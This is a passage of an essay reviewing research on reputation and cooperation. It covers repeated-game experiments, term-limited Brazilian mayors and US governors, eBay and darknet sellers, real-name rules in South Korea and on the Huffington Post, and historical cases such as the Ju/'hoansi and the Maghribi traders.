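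If that drift continued, cooperation would eventually disappear, but a single session is too short to show whether it does continue. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao and colleagues (2017) therefore had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each, online, over twenty consecutive weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, and then its timing settled. Roughly 40% of the players refused to follow the drift towards earlier defection, even though this cost them money. In the learning model that Mao and colleagues fitted to the results, a large enough minority of such people can stop the drift permanently, because a selfish player who often meets them earns more by waiting to defect.

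### How much of the past to show

A longer record gives others more information, but it also keeps old offences in view. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, with 368 students in Beijing in 46 groups of eight. In each round, the students played a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen, anonymous member of their group. Depending on the group, the screen showed what the two players had done in none, one, two, three or four of their most recent meetings. The experimenters could therefore control what players remembered about their current partner.

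When players saw no history, cooperation fell to about 10% of choices. With any history, it eventually rose above half. It peaked at about 60% when players saw two past meetings, which was significantly higher than when they saw four.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. As the visible history of unbroken cooperation grew longer, players became less likely to spoil it. But a longer history also kept old betrayals on the screen, and players gave more weight to betrayal than to cooperation. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers fitted it after the experiment, using two adjustable numbers to match four averages. The decline at four meetings is better established than the reason for it, and is much smaller than the jump from no memory to one meeting. The experiment concerns what two people remember of each other, not a public record. It has no bearing on last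 rounds, because the players did not know when the game would stop and the analysis left out the final rounds.

### What remains in the last round

In the market experiment by Bolton and colleagues, a seller gained 20 cents by keeping a buyer's money instead of shipping. With so little at stake, these experiments can show that a visible record or a later round changes what people do, but the percentages may not carry over to disputes over larger sums, such as the price of a new roof. The players were also anonymous, so friendship and family ties could not influence them. This makes it easier to attribute the effect to the record itself, though a bad reputation in a small town probably hurts more. The records were better than most real ones because sellers could not change their names and the computer kept complete and accurate records. eBay's users at the time, by contrast, left feedback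 on only about half of their transactions.

The short length of the sessions matters most for behaviour near the end, since many players are still learning when to defect. Yet some people cooperate even when they know that nobody can reward or punish them later, which discipline cannot explain. In a classroom version of the buyer–seller game, played once by each student, Bolton and colleagues found that 37% of 30 sellers would ship. In the longer markets, their statistical model implies that a seller who had shipped the previous order would ship again in round 30 roughly 15% of the time with feedback and 35% of the time with a fixed partner. Both figures are imprecise because few buyers were still ordering by then.

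Two more classroom games help to explain why some sellers shipped. In one, the experimenters gave the buyer an extra 70 points whatever happened, so a seller who kept the money left both players with 70. Only 7% of sellers shipped. In the other, the order was placed at random instead of by the buyer, and 33% shipped, almost as many as in the original game. Most of the sellers who shipped therefore seem to have disliked ending up with everything while the buyer had nothing. Few can have been returning the buyer's trust, since sellers shipped nearly as often when no buyer had trusted them. Some may also have wanted to look decent to the experimenters, but that could be tested only by comparing how people act when watched and when unwatched.

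There were too few sellers of this kind to sustain a market by themselves. In the strangers market, only about 4% of buyers still ordered in the last round. But these sellers have the same effect as the tit-for-tat player in the model of Kreps and colleagues, giving selfish sellers a reason to keep a clean record until near the end. If buyers knew that no such sellers existed, trade in the feedback market would unravel as well.

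## Field data on officials, sellers and managers near the end of their time

Outside the laboratory, people seldom face an end date that someone else has set. A shopkeeper chooses when to close, and he may close because he has been cheating customers and losing them. So if he behaved badly in his final months, the coming closure may not be the reason. Term limits avoid much of this problem because the law sets an official's last term in advance, regardless of how well he performs.

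### Audited mayors in Brazil

In 1997 Brazil amended its constitution so that mayors could run for a second consecutive term, but not a third. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money since 2001. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports on 476 municipalities, 270 with first-term mayors and 206 with second-term mayors. They counted money as involved in corruption if the auditors linked it to rigged purchasing, diversion of funds or inflated bills. In Itapetinga, the town called for bids on school lunches one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

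On average, 5.5% of the audited money involved corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, so mayors who could run again stole about a quarter less. Adjusting for differences between the mayors, towns, states and audit rounds widens the gap from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Second-term mayors could run again after sitting out a term, so they were not strictly in a last round. But only 12% of them won the office back in 2008, and any who hoped to had a reason to behave, which would make the gap smaller.

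Towns that re-elect their mayors may tolerate more corruption, so Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won in 2000 with towns where he had narrowly lost. The outcome of such a close race is close to chance. The gap in corruption was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the curve they fitted. These estimates are rough because there were only 328 towns, and the one from the most flexible curve is compatible with no gap.

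The gap in stealing was 3.4 percentage points even when Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who looked likely to win again. That comparison helps account for political skill, which may help mayors both win elections and steal. Screening by voters should narrow the gap, because if voters throw out thieves, the mayors who survive should be more honest than the newcomers.

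The possibility that mayors learn to steal is harder to rule out. When second-term mayors were compared only with first-term mayors who had held the office years earlier, the gap was 3.8 points. Adding first-term mayors who had been local legislators reduced it to 2.7 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. Better evidence comes from offences that voters hardly notice, such as storing medicine badly or awarding a contract with too few bidders when the town still got what it paid for. Second-term mayors committed these about as often as first-term mayors did. If they had learned how to get away with things, they would presumably have committed more of these too.

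First-term mayors also have more reason to bribe an auditor. If they did, the gap should have been wider in an election year, or among mayors from the same party as the president or the state governor. It was not wider in either case, but this is only indirect evidence that they did not bribe auditors.

The gap in corruption between first- and second-term mayors was only 1.4 points in towns with a local radio station or newspaper, but nearly 10 in the roughly 80 towns with neither. Ferraz and Finan's explanation is that a corrupt mayor gains little from behaving well if reporters are likely to expose him before the election anyway. He steals at once, the voters remove him, and the mayors who reach a second term are mostly honest. Without local media, he can pass for honest until his last term. On this account, local media lead elections to screen out corrupt mayors instead of disciplining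 them. The estimates fit, since first-term mayors were more corrupt in towns with media than in towns without, and second-term mayors were less so. But a slightly different model, in which voters find out what the mayor did instead of what kind of man he is, predicts the reverse, as Ferraz and Finan acknowledge, so the theory could have fit either result.

### Measuring discipline and screening apart

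Ferraz and Finan try to rule out screening, while Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, measure both screening and discipline among American governors between 1950 and 2000. In that period, fourteen states that had limited their governors to one term began to allow two.

Alt and colleagues isolate discipline by comparing first-term governors under the old and new rules. All of them have won the office once, but only those under the new rule can run again. The researchers isolate screening by comparing governors who cannot run again, who are newcomers under the old rule and have already won re-election under the new one. Neither group faces another election, so a difference in their performance cannot come from the incentive to win one.

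To illustrate their model with made-up numbers, suppose half of all candidates are competent. A competent governor always gets a good result by working hard, and gets one 60% of the time otherwise. An incompetent governor never gets one. Governors work hard only if they can run again, and voters re-elect only those who got a good result.

- A first-term governor who cannot run again has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of a good result.
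- A first-term governor who can run again has a 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 chance, because he works hard if he is competent.
- A second-term governor who cannot run again has a 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 chance. He coasts, but he must be competent to have got this far.

Discipline therefore adds 0.2 to the chance of a good result and screening adds 0.3.

Alt and colleagues measured performance by spending, taxes, the state's borrowing costs and its economic growth. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, each state's trend and national changes from year to year. The table compares two groups of governors with first-term governors who could not run again.

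| | First-term governors who could run again (discipline) | Second-term governors who could not (screening and experience) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Borrowing cost | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Yearly economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 points higher, not statistically significant |

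The two effects are about equal in size, at least for these governors and these measures. The last column combines screening and experience, which the method cannot separate because nobody can become an experienced governor without first winning re-election. Low spending is also a debatable sign of good government. Alt and colleagues use it because earlier research found that voters punish governors who raise spending and taxes quickly.

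The chance to serve two terms may also attract better candidates, which would inflate both estimates. Governors under the new rule had more prior political experience, but the difference was less than two years and not statistically significant. Some states may also have changed the rule to keep a popular governor. When Alt and colleagues excluded governors who were in office when the rule changed, the tax estimates barely moved and the others grew. A separate comparison of states with a two-term limit and states with none gave weaker support. Under second-term governors who could not run again, taxes were about 3% higher and borrowing costs about 0.12 percentage points higher than under those who could, but spending and growth did not clearly differ.

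Timothy Besley and Anne Case had found that governors who could not run again taxed and spent more between 1950 and 1986, but the difference faded when they added later years. The same method offers an explanation. In the early years, most of these governors were serving under one-term limits. Later, more of them had already won re-election, and their greater competence made up for their weaker incentive to perform well. Comparing officials who can run again with those who cannot can therefore show no difference even when the prospect of re-election does discipline officials.

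Weaker discipline can even help voters choose between officials. An official with less to gain from re-election is more willing to follow his own preferences, so voters learn whether they share them. In *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, Smart and Sturm use a model to show that a two-term limit can leave voters better off for this reason.

### Sellers with a name to lose

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before his first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week afterwards. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first one and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

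The fall in sales looks like screening by buyers, and the later patterns fit what we would expect if discipline had weakened. A seller with a damaged reputation has less to protect, and one about to leave has almost nothing. But a seller who falls ill or takes on too much work would also post parcels late, collect complaints and eventually give up, without planning to cheat. Buyers may also be more willing to complain about a seller after someone else has. Sellers choose when to leave, so the timing alone does not show which explanation is right.

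Even the fall in sales could have another cause, since a seller who has become careless may also write worse listings. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names. The seller, team member John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared pairs of similar lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. He gave every buyer the same service.

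Across 198 pairs, 63% of the lots sold under the established name and 56% under the new ones. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay about 8% more to the established name, although the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. In a smaller follow-up with 35 pairs, one or two negative ratings on a new name did not detectably change what buyers would pay. This result fits poorly with the sharp fall in sales that Cabral and Hortacsu found after a first negative rating.

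Random assignment rules out differences in goods, skill and service, which could explain the results of ordinary eBay studies. But Swanson behaved the same way under every name, so the experiment shows only how buyers respond to a seller's record and is not evidence that the premium makes sellers behave better.

A dealer who takes a buyer's money and keeps the postcards gains about the price of one lot. If he loses his name as a result, he also loses the premium of about 8% on every later lot, so by a rough calculation honesty pays if he expects to sell more than about twelve. A dealer who plans to leave, however, may be able to take fifty orders before the first complaint appears, and he would have to expect more than 600 later sales for honesty to pay.

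### Exit fraud on darknet markets

In exit fraud, often called an exit scam, a seller builds a good reputation, takes payment for a last batch of orders and disappears. Darknet markets, hidden websites where people sell drugs and other illegal goods, are especially exposed to it because buyers cannot sue and sellers are anonymous. Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, studied eight of these markets between 2011 and 2023. The largest, Alphabay, had about 6,100 sellers and took in an estimated $219 million.

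On most of the markets, sellers with better ratings lasted longer, but ratings did not predict which sellers would disappear soon. A statistical model that also used other information about the sellers predicted who would leave within one to three months better than ratings alone did. Cuevas and Christin also coded more than 15,000 forum posts and comments, and found that what people wrote about sellers helped to explain how long those sellers lasted but was little use for prediction.

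Ratings would give little warning of a seller's departure if sellers kept a good reputation for years and then used it to defraud buyers, but also if police arrested good and bad sellers alike, or if successful sellers retired or moved to another market. Cuevas and Christin can see that a seller has left but not why, so their results do not show how common exit fraud is. Many of these markets offer escrow, which holds a buyer's payment until the order is settled. This protects buyers even from a seller who no longer cares about his reputation.

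Long records are still useful for choosing among sellers who intend to stay. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, use a model based on eBay data to estimate that after 25 transactions buyers can identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings are biased. But 25 honest transactions give buyers little idea of when the seller plans to leave.

### Chief executives before retirement

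A chief executive about to retire may also have little reason to care about the distant future. Research spending lowers this year's profit, which may determine his bonus, while his successor is likely to get the credit for any results. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, found that chief executives of research-intensive companies tended to spend less on research in their final years. Those who owned more of the company's stock made smaller cuts. This supports the explanation, because shares give a departing executive a stake in what happens after he leaves, much as a departing shop owner has a stake if he can sell the shop's name.

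The main rival explanation is that companies in trouble cut research and also replace their chief executives. Dechow and Sloan found no sign that poor performance caused the cuts. But in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman (1993) estimated the effects of the departing executive, his successor and poor performance together, and concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes in research spending. If executives did use their discretion, they seem to have done so mainly at companies already doing badly.

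Boards can hasten or delay a chief executive's departure, so its timing, unlike that of a mayor's term limit, depends partly on how the company is doing. The evidence that a short horizon leads executives to cut research is therefore much weaker than the evidence on Brazilian mayors. It also has less to do with reputation, since an executive may cut research because of how he is paid, and doing so need not break any norm.

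## Natural experiments on anonymity and real names online

People who write on the internet can often leave their records behind, unlike mayors and chief executives, who act under their own names. How easily people can do this online depends on a website's rules and sometimes on the law. When the rules or the law change on a particular day, researchers can compare what people wrote before and after. They call this a natural experiment because someone else made the change, for reasons unrelated to the research.

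### Does anonymity loosen restraint?

In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, Suler (2004) named the familiar tendency of people to say and do things online that they would not face to face. This includes what Suler calls toxic disinhibition, such as insults and threats, but also benign behavior, such as confessing fears to strangers or going out of one's way to help them.

Suler lists six causes, and only anonymity has much to do with reputation. A writer nobody can identify can keep what he does online separate from the rest of his life, where it might harm him. The other five can work even among people who know each other's names: they can't see one another frown, they may wait days for an answer, they read messages in a voice they have imagined, the exchange can feel like a game, and they see no reminder on the screen of who is in charge. The article includes no measurements, so it doesn't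 establish how much of the effect comes from anonymity.

Other psychologists doubt that anonymity removes norms. They think an anonymous person becomes more inclined to follow the norms of the immediate group, whatever those are. Postmes and Spears (1998), in *Deindividuation and antinormative behavior*, pooled experiments on deindividuation, the loss of self-awareness that crowds and masks supposedly cause, and found little evidence that it makes people break norms in general. PsyPost, describing a review of 60 studies, reports that people behaved in a "deindividuated" way mostly when they thought the behaviour appropriate.

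PsyPost also describes a Halloween experiment in which children could take extra sweets or money from a table. Most of the children in a group did what the first child did, whether that was stealing or not. But the first child was more likely to steal when anonymous or in a group, so each account explains part of what happened.

The two accounts imply different effects for real-name rules. If anonymity loosens restraint, real names should improve manners everywhere, but if people follow the group, real names should help only where the group expects good manners.

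Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, tried to separate three conditions that usually occur together online. They randomly paired 142 students in Israel, and each pair had to agree on a solution to a dilemma by typing to each other. According to Scientific American, some students told their partners identifying details about themselves, some could see a side view of their partner's body through a webcam, and some had to keep near-constant eye contact through a close-up camera on top of the computer. The experiment included all eight combinations of these conditions.

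Lapidot-Lefler and Barak found that eye contact had a significant effect on hostility, with students twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden. Anonymity, which they had expected to matter most, had no significant effect by itself, and neither did invisibility. Anonymity still played some part, because the effect of eye contact depended on it. With only about nine pairs in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of anonymity. It is weaker evidence about reputation than about eye contact, because a student who gives his details to a stranger for one conversation has little reputation at stake when the stranger is unlikely to use them later.

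### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2005 a woman on a South Korean subway train refused to clean up after her dog, and another passenger posted her picture on a popular website. Within days, strangers had found out who she was and were asking for information about her parents (Cho and Kim, 2012, *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*). She became known nationwide for a single act, while the people who punished her stayed anonymous.

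Cases like this one led the government to extend an earlier rule. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, a 2004 amendment to the election law already required people to verify their identities before posting on election-related websites. From July 2007, the largest portals and news sites also had to verify users' identities before letting them post. According to *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, the 2012 Constitutional Court of Korea decision that ended the rule, a credit agency usually checked the user's name and resident registration number, a national identity number. The site then had to keep the identifying information for as long as the post stayed up and for six months after it came down. A site that defied an order to comply could be fined up to 30 million won, or about $30,000.

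The rule covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 users a day. It did not cover blogs or social networks, and it did not require sites to display real names. Most sites kept showing nicknames, so readers had no new information for screening, and any improvement had to come from writers who feared that the police or a court would find them.

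Cho and Kim collected posts from two political forums subject to the rule. One belonged to a large portal and used nicknames, which users could change only by cancelling their accounts and signing up again. The other belonged to a newspaper and had always shown real names. They counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words, and made the same comparison for the previous summer, when there was no new rule.

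| Forum and year | Posts with swear words, 60 days before late July | 60 days after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nicknames, 2007 (rule begins) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names, 2007 (rule begins) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing fell on the nickname forum, where the rule could make a difference, and barely moved on the real-name forum. Cho and Kim conclude that the rule worked, at least in the aggregate. But the last row shows that swearing on the real-name forum fell by 1.7 percentage points in 2006 without any new rule, more than the 1.45-point fall on the nickname forum when the rule began. With only one forum of each kind, it is hard to tell whether a fall of this size came from the rule or from an ordinary summer change in the topics people discussed.

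The rule also changed less than its name suggests. Most large Korean websites already checked registration numbers when people signed up, so existing users did not have to do anything in July 2007, and the authorities could have traced many of them before then. For these users, the law and its publicity mainly served as a reminder that they could be traced. If the fall in swearing was real, it supports the idea that discipline depends on what people expect, since their actual exposure had hardly changed.

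Cho and Kim then followed the 199 people on the nickname forum who had sworn in the month before the rule. In the month after it, 32% of them swore again. The equivalent figure a year earlier was 30%, so people who swore were no less likely to do so again, though they may have done it less often. Cho and Kim also report that the heaviest posters became more likely to swear again. However, their model compares each group of posters in 2007 with the average for all posters in 2006, and people who post every day have more chances to swear than the average poster, with or without the law.

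A study by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found an even smaller effect, with the rule reducing malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). One possible reason is that tracing a writer matters only if someone then acts against him. Prosecutors might pursue a serious libel, but they would not pursue most people who were merely rude.

### The breach and the court

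AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported that in July 2011 hackers stole the personal information of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two sites run by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and resident registration numbers, according to IEEE Spectrum. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, argued that the real-name rule had made the breach worse. That is partly right, because the rule gave sites a legal duty to keep identifying information. But Korean companies collected registration numbers before the rule existed, so hackers would have had a lot to steal without it. Hackers could also use a stolen name and number to post as somebody else, which undermined the rule itself.

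An online newspaper challenged the rule, as did three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck it down. The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that checking identities was a suitable way to pursue it, but they held that the state had less intrusive means. The police can often trace a writer through an internet address, and victims can sue for damages or ask a site to remove a post. Someone determined to hide could evade the rule by using another person's registration number, much as they could evade an ordinary investigation by using another person's computer. The court thought enforcing existing laws would deter abuse better than collecting everyone's name in advance.

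The judges also found that the rule did too little good to justify the harm it caused. Users could move to foreign websites, or to social networks, which were exempt. YouTube had already avoided the rule in 2009 by turning off uploads for its Korean country setting, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). The regulator's research gave no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory posts. The judges thought it very likely that people unsure of what the law prohibited would keep lawful opinions to themselves. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number could not post on sites that relied on those numbers.

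The decision did not end identity checks in South Korea. In 2022 the same court voted five to four to uphold a similar requirement for message boards run by public institutions (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

Evidence from China, which tightened its real-name rules in 2017, is mixed. Li and Hui (2019) studied 1.9 million posts on three forums and found that the rules reduced the sharing of pirated material only very briefly, and that piracy increased in the long run. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment sites that introduced verification at different times, and found that information quality improved on the site that had adopted it. Real-name rules may discourage false investment tips more easily than piracy because investors who lose money have a reason to complain, but neither study tests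 this.

China has since changed who holds the identity data. Under its *Measures for the Administration of National Network Identity Authentication Public Services*, in force since July 2025, people can register with a state service and give websites a code instead of their name and identity number. This leaves less data for hackers to steal from each company, but the state can trace writers as easily as before.

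### From throwaway names to Facebook names

The Korean rule made writers easier to trace, or at least made them more aware that the state could trace them, but left their public names alone. The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed the names themselves. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, used its changes to separate three properties of an online name:

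- Traceability is whether somebody, such as the police, can link the name to a real person.
- Durability is how hard it is to drop the name and get another.
- Connectedness is how far the name links what someone writes in one place to the rest of his life.

Until December 2013, people could comment on the Huffington Post under any name and easily switch to another, and trolls ran several accounts at once. The site then required commenters to authenticate their accounts through Facebook, but still let them appear under a nickname. This made names harder to replace, but did not tie them much more closely to commenters' identities elsewhere. In June 2014 the site moved its comments to Facebook's own system, which showed each person's Facebook name and picture and, depending on their settings, could also post the comment on their Facebook page.

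Moore and colleagues collected 45 million comments from January 2013 to early 2015 and scored them for cognitive complexity, a psychological measure that a computer calculates by counting certain kinds of word. Long words and words such as "because", "should" and "perhaps" raise the score, while negations and words of certainty such as "absolutely" lower it. Earlier research found that the score correlates with how well people justify their claims. The score doesn't measure politeness, so a well-argued insult could score highly.

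The average score rose after the first change and fell after the second. Since the first change drove out fake accounts, the average could have risen without anyone writing differently. Moore and colleagues therefore looked at 47,657 people who commented both before and after it. These people's scores rose by 0.24 points, about three quarters of the gap an earlier study found between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament.

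This suggests that people changed how they wrote, but not necessarily because they began to worry about their names. With fewer trolls to answer, the same person might write a more thoughtful comment without considering their reputation. There was also no comparison with a similar website that hadn't made the change, so other events in those months could have contributed. And authentication made commenters more traceable, at least to Facebook, at the same time as it made their names more durable.

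The fall after the second change is harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues could match only 8,805 people across it, all of whom had already been using their Facebook picture on the Huffington Post. The change made them little more recognisable to other commenters, who could already see their faces before June 2014, but friends and relatives might now see their comments on Facebook. Moore and colleagues suggest that this shift of audience matters. Someone writing partly for his friends may have less reason to justify himself to a stranger who disagrees. But the layout of the comment section changed too, and people may simply write differently on Facebook.

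### Named and angry

In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016), Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey analysed more than 500,000 comments on about 1,600 petitions on a German website, where signers could choose whether to show their names. Those who showed their names were more aggressive than those who hid them.

Rost and colleagues' explanation is that someone who attacks a politician or a company for breaking a norm may see himself as defending the norm, and may want credit for it. An anonymous attack earns him no credit and carries less weight. People who read a petition's comments also tend to agree with the petition, so a harsh comment under his own name can improve his reputation with the audience he cares about. This fits the view that people follow the norms of the group around them. It also fits the theory of reputation, which predicts that people will do what their audience rewards,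 whether or not it is polite.

However, commenters chose whether to show their names, which weakens the comparison. People who were sure of their cause may have been both angrier and more willing to sign. Cautious people, or those with nervous employers, may have both written mild comments and hidden their names. The study is good evidence that many people will be aggressive under their own names, but not that making the others sign would have made them more aggressive.

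Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen (2022) question whether the internet changes people's behaviour much. For *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, they ran surveys and experiments with more than 8,000 people in the United States and Denmark. People found political discussion more hostile online than offline, but those who were hostile online were mostly the same people who were hostile offline, and they tended to be strongly driven by status. Bor and Petersen attribute the difference to visibility, since a political rant that six people would hear at dinner can reach thousands in a comment section.

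Much of their evidence is self-reported, and it concerns politics, where hostility can win admirers. Within those limits, it counts against real-name rules. A man who rants about politics at dinner already does so in front of people who know his name, and their disapproval has not stopped him. A website might do more by removing his comments or blocking his account, provided he cannot quickly return under another name.

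### Legal names and lasting names

These cases involve three different arrangements, each with its own audience and penalty, although debates about online anonymity often treat real names as a single remedy.

| What the writer has | Who can hold his words against him | What he could lose | Where it was tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An identity that the state can trace | Police, prosecutors and courts | Money or liberty, if somebody brings a case | South Korea and China |
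| His legal name on display | Anyone, including his family and employer | His standing in any part of his life | Huffington Post from June 2014; signed petition comments |
| A lasting pseudonym | Other users of the same site | Whatever standing he has built up under that name | Huffington Post from December 2013 to June 2014 |

A legal name seems to put the most at stake, and using one now exposes people to far more than it once did. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* points out that typing a name into a search engine brings up a huge and permanent collection of information about its owner. Any angry reader can look up a commenter who signs his name. Some people will write more carefully as a result, and others won't write at all. People with unpopular but reasonable opinions have the most reason to stay silent, so a forum can lose them while keeping those who enjoy a fight.

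A lasting pseudonym limits the penalty for bad conduct to the place where it happened. The people who judge the writer have seen what he wrote there, and they cannot get him fired for it. Keeping one name also addresses the weakness that Friedman and Resnick found in names that are easy to replace. Tracing a writer's real identity is still useful for crimes and serious libels, where losing a pseudonym would be too small a penalty. The same distinction applies to AI agents. An identifier that a court can use to find out who runs an agent is different from a name that the agent has reason to protect.

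The Huffington Post is the best of these cases for lasting pseudonyms, but Moore and colleagues did not compare commenters who had a following on the site with those who did not. A person who has commented for years under one name has more to lose than someone who opened an account yesterday, so if reputation was behind the improvement, it should have been greater among commenters with a following. The result shows that people can write better comments without using their legal names, but not how much of the improvement came from concern for their reputations.

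## Historical evidence: from community memory to formal records

A website stores what its users write, so a pseudonym can have a record that lasts for years without anyone having to remember it. Before writing, people had to remember what others had done and pass it on by talking. Merchants, judges and governments later wrote some of this down. Written records spread reputations further, but they also changed who could see a record, respond to it or let it be forgotten.

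### Talk in a small camp

In the 1970s, the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari lived mainly by hunting and gathering, in settlements of 20 to 40 people. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed notes on 308 of their group conversations, about half from 1974 and half from 1996–97. Someone criticised someone else in 171 of the conversations, and someone offered praise in only 22. People complained about neglected relatives, troublemaking, drunkenness, forbidden affairs and men who acted like big shots. About a fifth of the criticism was mockery or mime, and about a third was harsh.

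The offender was present or within earshot in 69% of cases. In another 21%, close relatives were there and would clearly pass the message on. Offenders could therefore answer the charge, but they seldom did, because arguing back risked a fight.

Only two of the 171 cases ended in ostracism. In 39% of cases, the most common outcome, the offender heard the criticism and showed no reaction. Wiessner estimates that about a third of these people later changed their behavior. One respected cattle owner, accused of not sharing meat, listened in silence. He then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared out the meat.

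If people drove somebody out, the camp would have lost a relative and perhaps a good hunter, so they held back. Everyone present joined in only 43 of the 128 cases of group criticism, so offenders usually had enough friends left to stay. Exile was not always permanent. A hunter whom others believed guilty of incest moved to the hills with his family in the early 1970s, but close relatives kept visiting him, and by 1996 he was a respected member of the community again.

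Most of this criticism was meant to discipline people, but the Ju/'hoansi also practised screening. They rarely scolded people who were always lazy or stingy. Such people had lower standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners.

We can't tell from the notes how well the discipline worked, because Wiessner could observe what followed a complaint but not the offences people avoided for fear of complaints. One offence could also set off several conversations, so the 171 cases are not independent.

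Camp life met all five of the plumber's conditions without written records. Everyone knew everyone else, remembered what they had done, and depended on them for food and help. News of criticism rarely left the camp unless it concerned violence or sex, or made a good story. No single person controlled this shared memory, and when a complaint seemed to come from pure jealousy, others told the complainer to be quiet. Wiessner doubts that these methods would be enough in a larger, less mobile society.

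### Letters between merchants

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in Muslim North Africa and Sicily, faced this problem of distance in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send pepper to an agent in Palermo. The agent could sell it, report a lower price and keep the difference. Historians know about these traders mainly from letters in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded papers that might contain the name of God.

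The economic historian Avner Greif argued from 1989 onwards that the traders controlled their agents through what he called a coalition. Members hired only one another and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. An agent who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat himself, much as the standing rule lets Anna refuse to help Dan without losing her good reputation.

Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing would join the boycott, because hiring an agent with a clean record would save him money. Such an agent expects work from many merchants, so he has a lot to lose by stealing. An agent whom nobody else will hire can lose only his present job, so his employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest. This holds even if the merchant thinks the cheat is no worse a man than anybody else. The boycott needs no organiser and no moral outrage, but each merchant has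 to expect the others to refuse the cheat too.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject this account. They point out that the traders set up partnerships by legal deed, had courts certify their letters, and sued one another. The traders also did business with Muslims, whom the coalition could not have punished by exclusion. News also travelled slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died.

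In his reply, *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) accepts that the traders used courts but doubts that courts could control an agent overseas. He finds at most four lawsuits over agency among Maghribis in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. In one of them, a trader waited about ten years before suing a partner who had never sent him accounts or money. Muslims made up no more than about 2% of the known agents and partners. Although news travelled slowly, a merchant didn't need to hear of every offence, as long as he could find out about an agent before hiring him. About 15% of the letters' content concerns other traders' behaviour.

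The two sides also disagree about whether the traders ever punished anyone collectively. In 1055 Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, complained in a letter that everyone was accusing him of taking a Maghribi's money, and that the rumoured sum had grown to 1,000 dinars. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie found that the letter mentions Sicily only in the recipient's name. They found only one correspondent who had stopped writing to Abun, and they note that the two were doing business again within four years. They also think the accusation may have concerned an inheritance, and that Abun had faced it in court.

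Greif replies that the word they read as "court" means any hall where people gather. He adds that Abun complained in another letter that nobody would go into business with him. This is good evidence that people Abun had not harmed turned against him, but not that a whole trading community boycotted him.

The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) accept that a web of trusted associates helped to enforce agreements, though they deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, also finds that the business community helped with enforcement, but not in the way Greif proposed.

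Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, quotes Goldberg's conclusion that there is no evidence the community ever excluded a full merchant. Bernstein argues that reputation could have worked without a formal coalition. Traders in each port knew one another well, and a few had links to other ports, so a merchant could reach someone who knew a distant agent through a short chain of contacts.

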